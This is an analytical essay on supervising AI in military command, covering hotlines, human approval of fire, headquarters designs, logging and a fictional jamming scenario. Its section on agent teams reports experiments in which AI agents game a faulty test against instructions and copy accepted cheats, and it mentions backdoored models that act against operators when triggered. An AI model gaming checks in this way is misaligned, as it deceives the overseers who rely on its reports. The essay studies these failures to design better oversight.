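On 11 September 2001, Russian President Vladimir Putin tried to call President Bush because the United States had raised its nuclear alert level. The White House could not reach Bush on Air Force One. Walker and Wehsener call this an accidental failure because nobody meant to block the call. An official authorized to reassure Moscow in Bush's place might have helped as much as a better aircraft radio.

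Adversaries can also attack a line or make people distrust it. In 2020, North Korea blew up the office it used for liaison with South Korea. Russian pranksters have got calls with several Western leaders by posing as other politicians. Convincing AI voice imitation would make this easier. A leader who fears an impostor may also ignore a genuine message.

Communication can fail for institutional reasons even when the equipment works. American officials have complained that their Chinese counterparts do not answer the military hotline. The scholar Tong Zhao attributes this partly to a Chinese fear that an opponent would use the line to spread disinformation. A government may also have no procedure for deciding who should call, or its leaders may prefer an ordinary messaging app, even though spies can read the messages and the app may stop working in a crisis.

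Some hotlines also become unreliable because they are neglected. The one between the Indian and Pakistani militaries was noisy and often broke down for decades, while the United States and Russia test theirs regularly. Walker and Wehsener recommend regular tests, rehearsals, and written rules on which incidents justify a call and who may send a message.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel might have been useful that spring, when American forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. China could have used it to deny that the ship carried nuclear components, though the Americans would then have had to decide whether to believe a denial they had expected anyway.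 The Americans would have had no AI incident to declare, because they did not yet know about the mistake. The channel would work better if either side could use it to ask for the evidence behind a move before anyone knows whether AI was involved.

### Human approval and pre-delegation

The argument for requiring a person's approval is that people can notice things machines may miss. Petrov doubted a warning for reasons outside his instructions. Requiring approval also lets a commander cancel an attack when the situation changes. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers. A Ukrainian drone maker said "everything will be dead" in the area the operators select. That would include a soldier trying to surrender, unless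 the drones could recognise surrender or someone could call them off.

Approval protects people less when the person giving it has no time or reason to disagree. Keating cites reports by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected suspected Hamas members as targets and was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. A rule requiring a signature would have changed little there.

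If defenders need approval before they fire, an enemy can disable the defence by jamming the channel they use to get it. Russia's V2U attack drone can reportedly work without a radio link (Tan, 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*), so drones like it can keep attacking while the defenders wait. A large attack can have the same effect without jamming. If 20 drones arrive within a minute and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the officer can approve only six shots, and 14 drones get through.

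In a Pentagon memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo is meant to get equipment to units faster and does not change the rules for using it.

Whether a defender should have permission to fire while cut off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a missile would kill 20 people at a base and an airliner carries 180, firing at an unidentified object would save lives on average only if the chance that it was a missile exceeded 90 per cent (180 ÷ 200). The Iranian crew that shot down Flight PS752 was beside an open airport with flights leaving all morning, so the chance that the object was a missile was probably far lower. If the object is certainly a small drone, however, the worst mistake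 may be to destroy a friendly one, so firing makes sense even when the chance that the drone is hostile is much lower.

Pre-delegation, or permission to fire given in advance, suits a base or ship facing small drones when it is limited to a place, a type of target and a few hours. Holding fire is more suitable near civilian air routes, unless the authorities close the airspace first. A commander can set the permission to expire automatically, so that nobody needs a working radio to withdraw it.

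The argument from delay is much weaker for nuclear weapons. A submarine that can survive an attack loses little by waiting a day, and its commander can use that time to look for other signs of what has happened. Land-based missiles are more vulnerable, which gives leaders a reason to launch them early or to delegate the decision. But a country with submarines at sea does not have to do either, and a mistaken launch could kill millions of people. An order to wait is therefore safer than permission to launch, even if contact was lost because the government is gone.

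## Proposals for organising and supervising a headquarters that uses AI

Rules about waiting, withdrawing or firing cover the unit that has lost contact, but do not settle how to organise the headquarters behind it, where software now prepares much of what a commander sees. American officers and researchers have proposed several designs for such a headquarters, but have tested very little of them.

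### Fewer people and shorter reports

Headquarters have grown as armies added specialists in areas such as space and information. According to American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025), the extra staff now bring diminishing returns. This is partly because each section has to reconcile its work with every other section's. Going from eight sections to twelve raises the number of pairs that must do this from 28 to 66.

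*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and keeping most of the part that coordinates that information and takes responsibility for it. The change would start with the running estimate, a staff section's regularly updated judgement of its own subject, such as fuel or enemy strength. Software would gather the data, update the estimate and assemble the briefing. Experienced officers would question the result, and the commander would still decide how much risk to accept.

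The design addresses two problems. Commanders often leave briefings with plenty of data but without the conclusions they need, and a large headquarters is easy to find by its vehicles and radio signals. Richards and Arrington also warn in War on the Rocks that officers may trust polished work that they did not build and cannot easily check, and may lose the habit of planning by hand. A small staff also copes less well with losing a section chief.

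Cutting staff posts may also do slower harm. Officers learn to challenge an estimate partly by writing many of them, and they get that practice in the posts that would be cut. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to turn one headquarters into a testbed, which would be a good way to find out whether this harm occurs, but the Pentagon does not appear to have done so yet.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose changing the information that passes through a headquarters rather than its staff. They argue that mission command depends on a lot of detail going up and brief guidance coming down. Software first "condenses" video, messages and reports into structured records that link people, places and equipment. It then "distils" those records into the few points a commander needs. A battalion commander who would have received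 40 updates about collapsed bridges gets a single warning that the main supply route is blocked, with a recommendation to use another within four hours.

The commander names three to five critical questions in advance to define what the software should treat as important. In a French system that Matei and Reed use as an example, fixed rules raise an alert for simple facts, such as damage to a bridge. People and software work together on harder questions, such as whether the enemy is changing its posture. People also review the accuracy of the alerts and adjust the thresholds.

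This scheme addresses overload, and short messages are more likely to get through a poor link. But a filter built around five questions may discard important information that they don't cover. If none of the invented brigade's questions mentions civilians, a report that the vehicles are buses could get low priority. The scheme also deliberately shows front-line units less, whereas the organisations that shared information most widely did best in NATO's simulations of broken links. Matei and Reed acknowledge another risk, that senior commanders who can see everything will be tempted to micromanage.

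The closest thing to a test is a simulation at the U.S. Military Academy, in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing at it from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. Most of the measures Matei and Reed propose for their own scheme also concern speed. They would count incoming data, time its processing and the decision, and track how often commanders adopt the software's recommendations, as a sign of trust. A staff that approved every recommendation without reading it would score very well on these measures. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes asking whether a system fits its surroundings well enough to support sound judgement. This is harder to measure, but asking it at Minab would have drawn attention to the age of the database.

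### Where people step in, and who answers

INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* observes that software has already filtered the information and shaped the options before they reach a person who only approves the final recommendation. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), from the National Defense University, proposes spreading human influence over the whole process. It adds a third arrangement, the human "near the loop", to the familiar "in the loop" and "on the loop".

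In the invented brigade, a person near the loop would set the question the software works on, because anyone who asks "how do we stop this column?" has already assumed the column is hostile. That person would also decide how high the software's confidence must be before it raises an alert. A human in the loop would approve steps that might widen the war, and a human on the loop would watch fast routine work and intervene when necessary. Authority would move between these arrangements as the pace, uncertainty and risk of escalation changed.

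Annett reports no test and gives no rule for who makes the change. That is a serious gap, because everyone on duty has to know which arrangement applies. Captain Riefkohl at Savo Island did not know he was in command. A watch officer would similarly misunderstand his own role if he believed the software was waiting for approval when it was set to act unless stopped.

She also wants legal and ethical limits built into the software, so that they apply however fast it runs, instead of being enforced by occasional outside reviews, but anyone who can edit the settings can remove them.

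Rosen and Anderson-Samways focus on accountability. They propose extending Directive 3000.09 to cover software that only advises. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to choose the target. People would review every AI-generated target at each stage, lawyers would review the software itself, and the system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning.

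Their other three recommendations are research, purchasing standards and training. The research would include tests on simulated "military ranges" and defences against sabotage, including models altered to behave normally in testing but act against their operators when triggered. The purchasing standards would require suppliers to declare where people cannot interpret a model's reasoning.

The reviews would take the most time. If four people in turn spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, they would need about 333 hours in total, about as much as 14 people working for 24 hours without a break. To follow the rule, a command would have to strike fewer targets or start earlier, which may be what it needs to do. Naming a responsible person is easy but, as with the pilots in the flight simulator, may do little to make anyone check more. The model's written reasoning is useful but can omit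 what led to its answer.

CSET's advice is for unit commanders, who could follow much of it without waiting for a new directive. A commander would specify when, where and for what purposes staff may use a system, since AI tends to fail in settings unlike its training data. Operators involved in lethal operations would have to pass an examination, and the unit would need regular recertification. A "responsible AI officer" would record mishaps and report them up the chain of command, much as safety officers do with accidents.

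That last comparison provides a precedent but does not test the whole package. The obvious drawback is that the package needs more people. The Pentagon's own responsible-AI division was short of staff, and an officer with several other duties would probably not investigate much.

### An Army prototype that kept no log

All these designs rely on someone being able to tell who did what on the system. In September 2025 the U.S. Army could not do this on the prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new platform for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders.

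In an internal memo on 5 September, the Army's chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log their actions. The platform also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One contained 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes Chiulli's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

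On such a system, an intruder who moved an enemy battalion on the map would look like any other user. After an error like the false report about the Chinese ship, investigators could not have found out who had entered the claim or who had read it.

Anduril, which led the project, called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the Army had worked with the developer to rank and reduce the risks (Collins, 2025).

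Public evidence of repairs is clearest for the unchecked software. By the summer of 2026, every application went through code scans and technical reviews, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). During a test, monitoring tools detected unusual behavior in one application and automatically quarantined it. Officials have been much less specific about logging and who can see what information.

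Making it easier to log in is a smaller fix that may help with both. An early version made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. Commanders had the suppliers change it so that soldiers log in once. If logging in is difficult, people leave a tablet logged in and share it, so the log records the wrong person.

The Army tested NGC2 for ten days in July 2026 with about 10,000 participants and declared it ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division used it, called it "functional but not optimized", according to Army Times' *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*. Connection problems temporarily cut some soldiers off from parts of the system. Others kept whiteboard maps because they were still learning to use the tablets.

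### Supervision as a list of jobs

"Human oversight" is too vague to put on a duty roster. Turning the proposals into specific jobs makes them easier to compare and to staff. The table shows one way to divide these jobs in the invented brigade, whose chief of staff runs the headquarters for the commander.

| Job | Who does it | What the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Change a model or threshold | The AI officer proposes, the chief of staff approves | Old and new setting, time and reason |
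| Check sources | An intelligence officer who did not prepare the recommendation | Which originals the officer opened, and how old they were |
| Stop a function | The watch officer, without asking | Time, function and reason |
| Restart it | The chief of staff, with the AI officer | What they checked first |
| Report errors | Anyone, to the AI officer | Who received the false output and who received the correction |
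| Practise without AI | The operations officer | Time taken and mistakes made |

Changing an alert threshold should require a second person's approval and a log entry, because the threshold determines what people see. Suppose the software raises an alert when it is at least 70 per cent sure that vehicles are military, and this produces 30 alerts a night. A tired officer raises the threshold to 90 per cent, the alerts fall to four, and the officer goes off duty without telling anyone. The next shift sees few alerts and assumes there is little military traffic on the road. Getting approval takes a minute, and the log entry lets the next shift find out about the change.

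Whoever checks sources has to open something that the software did not write. This would have meant reading the manifest and the intercept for the ship report, and looking at a recent image for Minab. Checking every item this way is impossible, so the brigade might do it for anything that could lead to an attack and for a random sample of the rest. The AI officer could estimate an error rate from the sample, which isn't possible from flags and complaints alone.

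Stopping an AI system should be easier than restarting it, because the watch officer may have only seconds and the staff can correct an unnecessary stop later. Air defence is an exception, since switching it off can leave the base exposed. There the watch officer also needs a fallback, such as a crew ready to control each launch.

The log needs to record the question, the answer, the model's version, the age of the data and what the person then did. It also has to keep working when the link fails, so the headquarters has to store it locally and copy it elsewhere later. When an answer proves wrong, staff can use the log to find everyone who received it. Somebody still has to tell those people, and Central Command's secrecy about Minab made that difficult.

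How often a staff should practise without AI is an open question. Four hours a month would take about 2.4 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. The operations officer could set the same kind of problem each time and adjust the time between sessions according to the results.

### Teams of agents

One officer can supervise one program in this way, but the Pentagon is now building systems made up of many. On 25 June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* lists the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners, and Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, as software suppliers.

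MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists decision-making and predictive targeting as the network's first uses. Units would draw agents from a common network instead of building their own tools. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO, describes the scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The official announcement says the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It promises rigorous testing and oversight, but gives no results and does not say who would supervise the agents.

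Supervising the agents may be the hardest part. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a Defense Department intelligence security official outside the programme says that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge, and the outlet adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. In the same article, the software founder Illia Pashkov, who thinks highly of agents' speed, says the danger comes from a confident agent when nobody restrains it, records its actions or answers for its decisions. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Army Cyber Command has mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents, including analysts.

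A headquarters with more agents than people can watch may want to have one agent check another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on what can go wrong. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions explicitly forbade.

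When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The cheating rate was 4 per cent when that record contained only honest work and 94 per cent when it contained a cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Telling agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led some to cheat without an example to copy.

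Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But the record still showed how the rejected cheats were done. Of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, nearly all of them after seeing it marked as rejected.

A planning staff made up of AI agents could fail in a similar way. Suppose a program rejects any plan that needs more fuel than the brigade has, and somebody has entered the stock as 10,000 litres instead of 100,000. Every plan that uses accurate consumption figures is rejected. One agent lowers the trucks' assumed fuel consumption until its plan passes, and the others find that plan in the shared folder and copy the figure. The commander then receives plans from three agents that agree about the fuel, which would look like independent confirmation.

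Warnings from honest agents helped, mainly when they came early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated even after a warning. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance only cut the share of agents copying the cheat from 96 to 68 per cent.

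Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and getting warnings to the team before that. For the brigade, this would mean checking plans against figures that the planning agents cannot see. Moving rejected plans out of the shared folder and showing them to a person also seems sensible, though Vaid did not test removal. Using new agents for each task might also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

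Choosing a better model can also make a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a brigade would have to test the version it uses. All these experiments involved code with one faulty test. Nobody knows how often a first cheat would occur in a military staff, or whether it would spread as easily through intelligence reports.

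A rival proposal, War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, treats agents as subordinates. It would place them under human commanders who are responsible for every risk, and judge them partly by how they perform when cut off. It would also qualify them task by task, because their abilities are uneven. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but failed twice at one that takes a person ten seconds. These results are a good argument for testing each task separately. However, the author's experience of command comes from a hobby, running agents in a basement to find underpriced computer hardware.

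### Six hours on old data

At 22:00, jamming cuts the fictional brigade's main link. A local model takes over, and the last map stays on the screen. Voice radio still works, but poorly. The link returns at 04:00.

| Time | Who notices | Who decides | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | The signals officer sees the link fail | The signals officer tells the watch officer in person | Nothing yet |
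| 22:05 | The watch officer sees the map's age turn red | The watch officer, without asking | Target rankings and automatic alerts go off |
| 22:15 | The AI officer confirms that the backup model is running | The chief of staff | Units report hourly by voice, and fuel and route tools stay on with figures entered by hand |
| 01:00 | An intelligence officer finds a 21:58 enemy position behind a new plan | The commander sends scouts before moving the reserve | The planning tool loses access to enemy positions |
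| 04:00 | The signals officer sees the link return | The chief of staff | Everything that is off stays off |
| 04:40 | The AI officer finds that the map matches the neighbouring brigade's | The chief of staff | Functions restart one at a time |

The mistake at 01:00 is plausible. The staff kept the planning tool because they needed its routes, and forgot that it also read enemy positions from the map. The officer who checked the source caught the mistake, but the staff would have found it three hours earlier if they'd had a list of the data each function uses.

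Different kinds of data would need different age limits. The time a position stays useful is the error the staff can accept divided by the speed of whatever is being tracked. If they can accept an error of one kilometre, the position of infantry walking at 4 kilometres an hour stays useful for 15 minutes, and that of vehicles driving at 40 kilometres an hour for 90 seconds. A bridge could stay on the map all night unless it is destroyed.

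The return of the link is also dangerous, because six hours of delayed messages arrive together and software that sorts them by arrival time will present a report from 22:10 as new. The functions therefore stay off until 04:40. The AI officer also uses the log to find every order and summary that was based on the old map, and tells the people who received them.

Using CSET's criteria, this brigade would have decided beforehand which functions to stop. Under Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal, it would also have named the person answerable for moving the reserve. Matei and Reed's short messages suit a bad radio. Annett's shift of authority happens at 22:05, when the software stops raising alerts by itself and people take over.

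The Machine Staff design would be under the most strain. If 30 units report every hour and each report takes six minutes to hear and plot, the work occupies three people full time. A headquarters that has cut its information producers to two would fall behind in the first hour, while one that kept a few trained reserves in other sections could manage.

Lawrence (2026), in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, reports that the Army's network command moved some network and command services from one theatre to another before the war, so that the theatre in crisis could concentrate on the crisis. Such a transfer would spare the brigade's technicians some work on a normal day, but it does not help a headquarters when an enemy has jammed its own link.

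### What the checks cost in time

Commanders buy this software to act faster than an opponent, so they may reasonably object to a design that adds approvals, source checks and stops. An enemy with fewer checks might move first. Annett herself writes that the advantage goes to those who can make choices "at computational speed".

However, much of the supervision, such as setting thresholds, qualifying operators and deciding what to switch off, happens before the crisis and takes no time during it. The software can also write most of the log by itself. Checks that interrupt the work can still save time. The Army War College team lost half an hour to a plan that needed resources the team did not have. A three-minute check would save more time than it took if it caught such a mistake in more than one plan in ten.

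The software is fast enough to leave time for checking its output, since the best tool in the Air Force's DASH sprints would still have been much faster than people with checking time added. A staff could also check more carefully where an error could do more harm, letting a supply request through unread but having someone open the sources behind a strike.

These proposals are weakest when a crew has seconds to act. No officer can open an original source before a missile arrives, and waiting for a second signature may only make the first shot late, so the checking has to happen earlier. Near Tehran in 2020, that would have meant comparing the Tor launcher's tracks with the airport's departures before Flight PS752 took off.
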